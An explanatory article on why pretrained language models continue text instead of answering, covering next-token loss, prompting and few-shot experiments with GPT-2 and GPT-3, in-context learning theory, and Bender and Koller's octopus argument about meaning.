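# Why Language Models Need Prompting or Finetuning to Be Useful, and the "Stochastic Parrot" Critique

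## What a language model is trained to do, and why that differs from answering

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build these models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they set the weights by having the network predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, the term Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic.

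A base model continues text, but people mostly want something else from it, such as an answer or a translation. They can use prompting or finetuning to get it. Prompting means wording the text that the model continues (the prompt) so that the likely continuation is what they want, without changing the model's weights. Finetuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. One kind of finetuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes a model towards outputs that score highly with a second model trained to predict what people prefer.

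There is a separate argument about what language models are doing when they work. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Both that argument and the practical problem of getting answers start from the fact that the models are trained to predict the next token.

### Tokens, loss and sampling

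A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of predicting the token that follows "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens, and does so again at every position in the text.

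The right answer is whatever token the author wrote next, so nobody has to label the text. This is called self-supervised learning, and it lets developers train on so much text. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on the later stages of training, gives a usual range of 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

At each position the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If the author wrote "all", the penalty in the textbook's example is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the author wrote "that", it is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

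loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t), summed over t = 1 to T

Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this average loss, then repeats the step with new text. The formula has no term for a user, a request or a fact. Predicting "Lima" lowers the loss only where "Lima" is the next word on the page.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses the standard derivation to show that the expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from that of the training data. The constant depends only on the data, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. For example, if a continuation follows a phrase in 21% of cases, the best possible predictor gives it a probability of 21%.

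*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the same loss as a "coverage metric", meaning that a model scores well only if it gives some probability to as much as possible of what people actually write. When the text continues in a way the model rated at one in a thousand, the penalty is 6.9, several times the penalties in the example above. A system that put all its probability on the single most helpful reply would therefore predict web text very badly.

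To produce text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always taking the most probable token gives generic, repetitive prose, while drawing in strict proportion to the probabilities produces too many odd tokens, which are individually rare but together quite common. The usual compromise is to divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

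Lowering the temperature makes the model favor its top-ranked next tokens more strongly, but doesn't change their order. If a question is most likely to be followed by another question, a low temperature makes that nearly certain. In training, the model always predicts the next token from real text, as *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* points out, but in generation each token it produces becomes part of the text it predicts from. Once that text contains a few lines of a quiz, more quiz questions are the likely continuation.

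### What follows a question on a web page

This behaviour puzzles people who meet a base model for the first time. In *Beginner question*, an undated post on the forum of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a user describes giving the sentence "What is the capital of Germany?" to Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta. The model produced a multiple-choice quiz with the options Columbus, Atlanta, New York and Denver, and marked Columbus as correct. The user reasonably expected the model to know the capital. Turning the question into a quiz is a good prediction of how a certain sort of web page continues, but leaving out Berlin is a weakness of a very small model.

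*How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, gives a clearer example. It prints real outputs from Ministral-3-8B-Base, a model that the French company Mistral released in December 2025. Given "List three causes of World War I.", the model produced text resembling a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers, timestamps and a line inviting further answers. The printed output contains no cause of the war. The university ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, a setting with little randomness, so chance probably doesn't explain the result.

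Even a much larger model continues the text it is given. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the line "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model correctly gave George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. When given an instruction, a model can fail to do the task at all. *Instructions and Alignment*, a set of university lecture slides (O'Connor, 2025), reproduces an example from early work with GPT, OpenAI's series of models, in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road."

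The cause is the variety of the training text. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, tutorials, news articles, forum threads and transcripts share no single way of responding to a reader. Some contain direct answers, while others contain debates, unfinished questions or mistakes that somebody is quoting to correct. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026), which still treats next-token prediction as the standard objective, says only that the continuation after a question "may take the form of an answer".

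How often it does so depends on what kind of document the question seems to come from. Let x be the text so far, and let d stand for a type of document, such as a quiz or a forum thread. Then

p(next | x) = Σ p(d | x) × p(next | x, d), summed over all document types d

Here p(d | x) is the probability that a text beginning with x is a document of type d, and p(next | x, d) is the probability that a given continuation follows x in documents of that type. The identity follows from the rules of probability and holds for any way of sorting documents into types. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied it to prompting in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, replacing the document type with a hidden "concept" behind each document. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them as the first to do so.

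Suppose the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?" appears on only three kinds of page. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of page | Share after the bare question | Chance that the answer comes next | Share × chance | Share after "Q: … A:" | New share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Forum thread | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
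| FAQ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| All pages | 1.00 | | 0.21 | 1.00 | about 0.83 |

After the bare question, an answer comes next 21% of the time. The other 79% of the time, the text continues with the next question on a list, a forum member asking whether this is homework, or an account of a holiday in Cusco, even though the weights may encode the fact about Lima.

More pretraining on the same text would not help. Suppose the loss scored only whether an answer comes next, which is true 21% of the time. A model that gives an answer a 21% probability would have an average loss of 0.51. A model that gives it 83% would be a far better assistant, but its average loss would be 1.44 because the text usually continues with something else. Pretraining would therefore push the second model back towards the first. This is called the objective mismatch, because predicting likely text and doing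 what the user asks are different goals, and improving at one can make a model worse at the other.

A language model can be better than people at predicting text and still be poor at answering questions. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had people compete with models at predicting the next token of web text. One experiment measured how often the first guess was right, and another measured how well the predicted probabilities fitted the text. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, two small, older models that make poor assistants.

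*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to imitate a large model's labels. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the collection, product pages 11.5%, comment sections 8.3%, question-and-answer forums 0.8% and FAQ pages 0.4%. These are shares of the whole collection, not of the documents that fit a particular prompt, so they cannot confirm or refute the invented figure of 0.1 for FAQs in the Peru example. They do show that little of the ordinary web consists of a question with a reply directly under it.

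Developers can change those shares. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture that best prepared a model for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the share of question-and-answer forums tripled to 2.4%. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* notes that base models are becoming more flexible as their data mixtures improve. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on the training data, so a figure for one base model may not hold for another.

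### What prompting and finetuning change

Rewriting the prompt as "Q: What is the capital of Peru? A:" adds evidence about the type of document, but no information about Peru. By Bayes' rule, the probability p(d | x) that text x comes from document type d is proportional to p(d) × p(x | d), the share of that type in the training data times the probability of finding exactly this text in it. For the shares to change as they do in the table, FAQ pages must put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it 108 times as often as question lists do, and 54 times as often as forum threads do. Ratios of this size seem plausible, since a bare list of questions rarely contains "A:".

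For simplicity, the table holds the chance of an answer within each kind of page fixed, but an "A:" makes an answer more likely on any page where it appears, including a list of questions. The new wording therefore changes both factors in the formula, and the total could well exceed 83%. Jurafsky and Martin use the same technique with "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", after which one would expect "Charles" to be the most likely next token, and "Darwin" the most likely token after "Charles".

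Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, came close to manipulating d directly. They put each document's web address at its head for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the last 10%. They then gave the finished model, which had 1.6 billion weights, everyday multiple-choice questions without any solved examples, and changed only the web address in front of the questions. The model got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an image board known for offensive content.

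Adding made-up addresses suited to each task barely helped an ordinary model, which had never seen addresses in this role. Its average over ten tasks rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. But each prompt already contained five solved examples, which may have left an address little to add. Gao and colleagues also trained each model only once. Their result supports the idea that a model can use evidence about the source of a text, but it does not show that every base model does so to the same degree.

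Solved examples are evidence too, and Xie and colleagues worked out how it accumulates. In their setting, each document comes from one concept, which is a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical machine for generating sequences. They prove that if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the weight of the others relative to it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so in the limit only the right concept counts. This holds even though a string of unrelated examples looks unlike any normal document. The theory assumes that the model has matched its training distribution exactly. It does not explain why, in their experiments on a small artificial data set, larger models made better use of the examples even at the same pretraining loss. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two further gaps: how a model acquires its concepts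 from real text, and how examples pick out the right one. The formula describes an ideal predictor well, but it is less clear how closely a real network follows it.

Finetuning changes the model and leaves the user's question as typed. In its simplest form, instruction tuning, the new data consists of requests paired with good responses, and the loss is normally the same next-token loss as before. But in the new data, a reply follows "What is the capital of Peru?" almost every time, so training the model to match the data now favours answering. If "Lima" is a single token and the model initially gives it a probability of 21%, the loss on that token is 1.56. The loss falls to 0.19 by the time the probability reaches 83%. RLHF differs more from pretraining because its score depends on preferences rather than on what some author wrote.

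The formula doesn't show what finetuning changes inside the model. Finetuning might alter p(d | x), so that the model treats a bare question as the start of a page where replies follow, or it might alter what the model expects within each kind of page. Marks and colleagues lean toward something like the first view. In their account, pretraining teaches the model to portray many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

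Traces of the pretraining mix of document types can survive finetuning. *the base model lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a conversation in which OpenAI's finetuned model o3 was summarising material from Reddit and wrote "Many of you", as if it were addressing Reddit users. This is a single anecdote, but it is the sort of slip one would expect if finetuning makes some document types more likely and others less likely without eliminating any.

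### Doing the task and understanding the text

The figures of 21% and 83% measure whether a model does the task. We can't tell from them whether it understands the text, because the same weights produced both. If the model understood the question about Peru when the prompt began with "Q:", it is hard to see how it failed to understand the same question without it. If it had no understanding to begin with, adding four characters to the prompt did not create any. A base model that replies to a question with a quiz has failed its user, but that failure is poor evidence about whether it understood the question.

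A correct answer is ambiguous too, because a program that stored FAQ pages and looked them up would also return "Lima". Marks and colleagues nevertheless argue that predicting text very well requires more than storage. They write that continuing a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" requires a model to understand the algorithm for multiplying long numbers. If they are right, a base model could have at least that kind of understanding even if it hardly ever answers a question. The University of New Mexico's page also describes abilities such as translation as implicit in the prediction task, but it does not claim that this is understanding in any deep philosophical sense, and it reports disagreement among researchers.

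The "stochastic parrot" critique applies to finetuned models as much as to base models. A polite and correct reply does not rebut it, because Bender and colleagues never claimed that the output would look bad. Counting right answers can settle whether a model does its task, but settling whether it understands first requires a definition of understanding, and the two sides do not agree on one.

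## GPT-2 and GPT-3: getting answers by wording the prompt

GPT-2 is a base model that OpenAI published in 2019, small enough to run on a laptop. In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper installed it to test it with a plain request, and reported the results in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with an invented politician, "the first president ever to resign under fire", who won a seat in Congress in 1887. The president in 1880 was Rutherford B. Hayes, and no American president resigned before Richard Nixon in 1974.

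Piper then added "answer in iambic pentameter" to the end of the prompt. GPT-2 continued the instruction like any other text, producing a story about a Mrs. Taylor, who died in 1899 and buried the question among some old documents. The output was not in verse and did not name a president.

The wording of the prompt explains some of this. Piper typed the question without a capital letter or a question mark, so it could be read as part of a sentence about somebody. GPT-2's continuation closes a bracket that the prompt never opened, as if the words belonged to an aside in a biography. Piper calls the model a very weak text predictor and prints one output for each prompt, so these are illustrations rather than a measurement. With a better prompt, the same family of models could answer simple questions. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues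 put a few questions with their answers before "Who wrote the book the origin of species?", and GPT-2 answered "Charles Darwin" with a probability of 83.4%.

### What a hint could get out of GPT-2

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted one model to do many tasks without separate training for each. Such a model has to estimate the probability of an output given the input and the task, or p(output | input, task). They pointed out that the task, input and output can all be written as ordinary text, and that web pages already contain examples by accident. In one page from their training data, a man who hates the word "perfume" says it is better in French, "parfum". To predict that page well, a model has to give a high probability to the correct translation. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, by getting better at prediction.

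The researchers tested the idea on news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after the last sentence. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often write it before a short summary. GPT-2 then wrote 100 tokens, and they kept the first three sentences. They scored the result with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Method | Average ROUGE score |
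|---|---|
| GPT-2, article only | 15.03 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2, article and "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| Best trained system at the time | 32.75 |

Removing the six-character hint lowered GPT-2's score by 6.4 points, so the hint was enough to change what kind of text the model produced. But it did little to improve how well the model could summarize. The summaries were barely better than sentences picked at random. Radford and colleagues say the output looked like summaries but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

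Translation has no equally common abbreviation, so the researchers filled the prompt with example pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence" and ended it with a new English sentence and an equals sign. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, GPT-2 got 5 into French and 11.5 into English. These scores are poor, and the best system trained without translated sentence pairs got 33.5 into English. But Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had tried to remove pages in other languages from the training data. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text.

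GPT-2 also did poorly on factual questions. With solved examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Alec Radford, tested the same way, got 14 out of 100, or 17 with generous marking. GPT-2 gave the Darwin answer the highest probability of all its answers, so that answer is weak evidence of how accurate the others were.

GPT-2's results on a test called LAMBADA show more clearly that a low score can come from an unclear task rather than a weak model. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 got 52.66% right. Most of its errors were words that could validly come next but could not end the sentence. These were good predictions, since nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence must stop after one more word. When the researchers excluded very common words such as "the" from the candidates, without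 changing the model, accuracy rose to 63.24%.

### Solved examples in GPT-3

A year later OpenAI had GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues dealt with the LAMBADA problem by changing only the prompt's wording. They rewrote each passage to end in a blank, followed by an arrow and the missing word. After several such passages, only a single final word fits the pattern. GPT-3 got 86.4% right with several examples in this format and 76.2% with none. With one example it got only 72.5%, perhaps because a model needs several examples to recognise the pattern.

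Putting solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens it could read at once. They compared this with one-shot prompts, with a single example, and zero-shot prompts, with only an instruction.

Here is a complete few-shot prompt for one of Brown and colleagues' tasks, recovering a word with a stray character or space between its letters. The first line is their instruction, and the words below it are new examples in the same format.

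```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
w.i n!d/o w = window
g!a r.d/e n = garden
b/r i!d.g e = bridge
p.l a!n/e t =
```

The continuation that fits is "planet". A zero-shot prompt would contain only the first and last lines. The actual few-shot test used 100 solved lines. The table gives GPT-3's results on this task and five others. All results except those for translation are percentages of correct answers.

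| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

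Adding solved questions to the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 27 points on WebQuestions and 7 on TriviaQA. The solved questions were about other matters, so they can't have supplied the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of what GPT-3 had seen. If so, much of the apparent ignorance behind its 14.4% score on WebQuestions without examples was a failure to produce the expected kind of answer.

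Examples did not help GPT-3 recover words spelled backwards. Even with 100 pairs like "taefed = defeat" in the prompt, which made the task clear, it got fewer than one in 200 right. The task is difficult partly because the model reads tokens, which often cover most of a word, so it has no direct access to the letters. But recovering words with stray characters inserted poses a similar difficulty, and GPT-3 got two in three of those right.

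The flat result on ARC Challenge probably has a different cause. The questions are multiple choice, and Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the listed options instead of letting it write freely. GPT-3 therefore couldn't give an off-topic reply even without examples, which left less for the examples to fix. This can't be the whole explanation, because examples raised accuracy from 57.6% to 65.4% on OpenBookQA, another science test scored the same way.

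When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a proposed news article, it still often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. They solved the problem by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt, which made "news site" a much more likely document type than "Twitter thread". People could tell the resulting articles from real ones only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

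### Recognising a task or learning one

Examples in a prompt might help by telling a model which of its existing abilities to use, or by teaching it something it could not do before. Brown and colleagues left this question open. They thought the answer could differ by task, since a model clearly learns translation in pretraining but probably learns word puzzles from the prompt.

Ten translated sentence pairs contain a tiny part of the French vocabulary, so a model that translates an eleventh sentence must have learned its French elsewhere. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) made this argument about few-shot prompting more generally in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They called the main function of few-shot prompting "task location", meaning that the examples pick out a task the model has already learned. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* calls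 the same idea skill recognition.

If examples only locate a task, a clearer prompt should be able to replace them. Reynolds and McDonell tried this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller versions of GPT-3. OpenAI's zero-shot prompt had asked a question, "What is the English translation of", followed by the sentence and "A:". Theirs put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. On the larger of the two models they got these BLEU scores:

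| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: … English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the new wording, ten examples raised the BLEU score by a tenth of a point. A single example lowered it, and from the outputs Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the model was treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuous story. They also found that with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model often produced no translation. Instead, it added another French sentence, or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in. An average BLEU score doesn't show this, because missing translations and bad ones both score low.

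This is good evidence that a low zero-shot score can result from the prompt, but the comparison has limitations. Reynolds and McDonell had the budget to test only one task. Their reruns of OpenAI's prompts mostly scored below the published figures, for reasons they could not identify. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3, using 64 examples, for a model that Reynolds and McDonell believed was the same size as theirs. That is higher than any score in their own experiment, so examples may still help in ways that a good instruction does not.

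Their advice for writing prompts follows from the same idea. A prompt should fit the continuation one wants and also be "inconsistent with undesired continuations". "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence fails this test, because more French could follow just as well. It helps a little to start a new line after the sentence, write "this French sentence" in the instruction, or put the sentence in quotation marks. Labels such as "French:" and "English:" work best, because almost any reasonable continuation after "English:" is a translation.

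A well-chosen prompt can still lead to a wrong answer. In one published example, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)) where f(x) = x × x, and the prompt ended with a sentence proposing to split the problem into steps. GPT-3 wrote out steps but arrived at 27 instead of the correct answer, 81.

### What happens when the examples are wrong

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested the two explanations more directly. Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Scrambling the labels should ruin the model's performance if it learns the task from these pairs, but should matter much less if the examples only help it recognise the task.

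"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" replaced every correct label in the prompt's examples with one drawn at random from the possible labels for that task. It tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on as many as 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. The models still did better than with no examples.

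Min and colleagues went further and made every label wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of having examples. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples. MetaICL, the other model they tested this way, kept at least 92% of the benefit on both kinds of task. But its developers had trained it further on few-shot prompts, so its results are weaker evidence about ordinary base models.

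Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. When the researchers replaced the reviews and questions with unrelated sentences, most models lost between 3 and 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to predict the label lost between 5 and 16 points. Including only inputs or only labels in the prompt removed most of the benefit. The models needed the examples to show what the texts were about, which answers were possible, and that an answer follows each text.

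These results are hard to explain if a model learns sentiment analysis from 16 film reviews. They fit the Bayesian account by Xie and colleagues, in which examples are evidence about the hidden "concept" behind a document. In one of their theorems, the error shrinks as each example gets longer, so the input text is evidence as well as the label. They illustrate the account with a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. The prompt ends at "Marie Curie was". The names and the sentence pattern already suggest biographies, where a nationality often comes next.

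Mathematically, a short prompt can be enough to choose among many tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes later work that drops the restrictive assumptions of Xie and colleagues. This work models text as a mixture of N components and shows that the error from not yet knowing the right one is at most log(N)/τ, where τ is the context length. Doubling the prompt length halves this bound, while doubling N adds only log 2 to the numerator. Learning a language from a prompt would take far more text than selecting French from what the model has already learned.

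However, Min and colleagues tested only tasks that a model could plausibly have learned during training. A model trained on web text has processed many film reviews, so it can classify a new one correctly even when the labels in the prompt are wrong. In the stray-character puzzle, the example pairs show that "p.l a!n/e t" should become "planet", so the results with random labels on film reviews don't show that random answers would be harmless there.

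Brown and colleagues regarded the word puzzles as their best evidence for real learning. GPT-3 could hardly do them without examples, and such artificial tasks were unlikely to be in its training data, though they could not confirm this. Their argument has a weakness, because the instruction is to unscramble the letters, but the letters are already in the right order and the task is to delete everything else. A person given only the instruction might also hesitate. The examples may therefore have raised the score from 8% to 67% by correcting a misleading instruction and showing GPT-3 that it should ignore stray punctuation, which it could already do.

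In a different test, GPT-3 used information that could only have come from the prompt. Brown and colleagues made up the verb "to screeg", defined it as swinging a sword at something, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out for ice cream. The definition was new, but using a newly defined word in a sentence is a familiar exercise.

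The only experiment here that fully controlled a model's training data suggests that prompts work by helping a model recognize what it learned in training. Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. The models improved with more examples when a prompt came from one of those five. With prompts from five new concepts, a small transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) failed to learn the task. The improvement also disappeared when a model was trained on only one concept, since it then had no others to choose between. But training on five concepts does little to encourage a general method for learning new ones, and GPT-3's training data was far more varied.

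On balance, examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 with familiar tasks such as translation, trivia and sentiment analysis mostly by helping it recognize the task. The evidence from 2020 to 2022 doesn't settle whether it also learned new tasks from a prompt.

GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right when the prompt included examples, and it doesn't seem to have done this by recalling stored sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 test problems and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which would be odd if it were looking up answers. This is evidence that it was calculating, though not necessarily that it understood arithmetic.

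### How fragile the prompts were

Because prompting works by giving the model hints, its results depend on how the hints are given. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave a version with 2.7 billion weights four labelled film reviews and asked it to label a new one. They tried all 24 possible orders of the four reviews, and repeated this for ten sets of reviews. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

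Zhao and colleagues also tried 14 more prompt formats, some written as questions and answers, others as conversations or imitation web pages. Average accuracy differed between formats, and in every format they plotted, accuracy still varied widely with the choice of example reviews. Using 16 examples did not remove this variation. On a test of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, going from no examples to one lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

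They traced much of this to GPT-3's tendency to give answers that were frequent in the prompt, especially those near its end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, even though half were positive. It also favoured words that are common in general. In the encyclopedia test, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both were correct equally often.

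This is compatible with the finding that wrong labels hardly matter, because a label can affect the output even if the model doesn't learn the task from it. A random mix of labels still shows which answers are possible, and on average it doesn't favour any of them. But four labels in an unlucky order make one answer more likely, regardless of the review's content.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by asking GPT-3 to label an empty input such as "N/A". A fair labeller would give each answer 50%. In one case GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. The correction divides the model's probability for each answer by its probability for the same answer after "N/A":

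adjusted score = p(answer | review) / p(answer | "N/A")

Suppose GPT-3 then assigns "Positive" a probability of 60% for a real review. The adjusted scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the label changes to "Negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points without new training or additional labelled data.

So a low score can hide considerable ability. With one of the researchers' prompts, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive. When they raised the probability required for a positive label from 50% to 68%, the same outputs gave an accuracy of 94%. The model had already ranked the reviews well, so anyone who tried only that prompt with the usual cut-off would have underestimated it. GPT-3's failures in the earlier table may also understate its ability, although its score on words spelled backwards was so low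 that a better prompt would have had to raise it a great deal.

Some of this fragility appears even with very simple artificial data. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and a prompt without examples sometimes beat a prompt with a few. They suspect that the unusual structure of a few-shot prompt lowers accuracy at first, until more examples make up for it.

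All these swings were found in base models from 2021 or earlier, and current chatbots may not share them to the same degree. In 2025, Gao and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant web address to the prompt could still sway a small base model. Chatbots, however, have also been finetuned. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that models such as ChatGPT can "fairly robustly" handle direct questions and instructions without carefully designed prompts. It gives no figure for this, and recognising what somebody wants is easier than giving the same answer however they phrase the question.

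Claude, a finetuned model, met the lower bar when Piper asked it for a poem. It wrote one that named Hayes. When Piper asked it to criticise the poem, it objected that "Rutherford" spoils the metre of the first line.

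## The octopus test: Bender and Koller's argument that text alone does not give meaning

A better prompt can get a correct answer out of a base model, but that doesn't show whether the model understands the question. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it gets. They objected to research papers and press reports that described models such as Google's BERT as "understanding" language. Their paper grew out of a long dispute on Twitter in 2018. The 2021 phrase "stochastic parrot" relies on their distinction between form and meaning.

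### Form, intent and meaning

Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or achieve by using language. Bender and Koller stress that intents concern something outside language, which may be a window somebody wants opened, but also a bank account or an imaginary world.

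They define meaning as a relation M between the set of expressions E and the set of intents I:

M ⊆ E × I

M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

The same words can serve many intents, so the definition needs a middle step. Each expression also has a conventional or "standing" meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. A listener identifies the standing meaning from the words, then uses what they know about the situation and the speaker to work out the intent. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener has to work out that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, gives a conversation in which A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A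 concludes that B recommends the umbrella, but B denies having said that.

Bender and Koller claim that a learner with only text can recover neither a speaker's intent nor the standing meaning of the words. The claim about standing meaning is bolder, because even people often miss what a speaker is hinting at.

### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. It also notices which words appear in similar contexts. But it has never seen the things A and B write about, so if shown a coconut and a mango, it could not tell which one the word "coconut" refers to. Bender and Koller assume here that the octopus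 has unlimited skill at prediction, so anything it still lacks must be something other than that skill.

The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It does well at small talk because messages about a pretty sunset mostly serve a social purpose and only have to be coherent, so fluent chat is weak evidence of understanding.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't build it, since it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies all the meaning herself, because she assumes that somebody meant something by the words and fills in what it was. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age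 of Large Language Models*, have since called this kind of effect "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add that it doesn't make every attribution of a mental capacity to a machine mistaken.

Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails here because a useful answer has to connect the words to real sticks and a real bear, and probably has to be new.

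Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear example, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a better prompt, in which a survivalist begins to give advice. One continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times and got seven, six, ten, five and a line of dialogue with no number in it. They concluded that GPT-2 could not solve such a problem, and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

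That prediction failed almost at once. GPT-3, another pure language model, could usually add three-digit numbers. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct sums from GPT-3, and sensible advice about bears after some work on the prompt. Michael also explains why GPT-2's failures were poor evidence. The octopus has to do exactly what it practised, producing B's replies. GPT-2 was tested on a task it wasn't trained for, so its answers may only reflect the mismatch between its training objective and the test.

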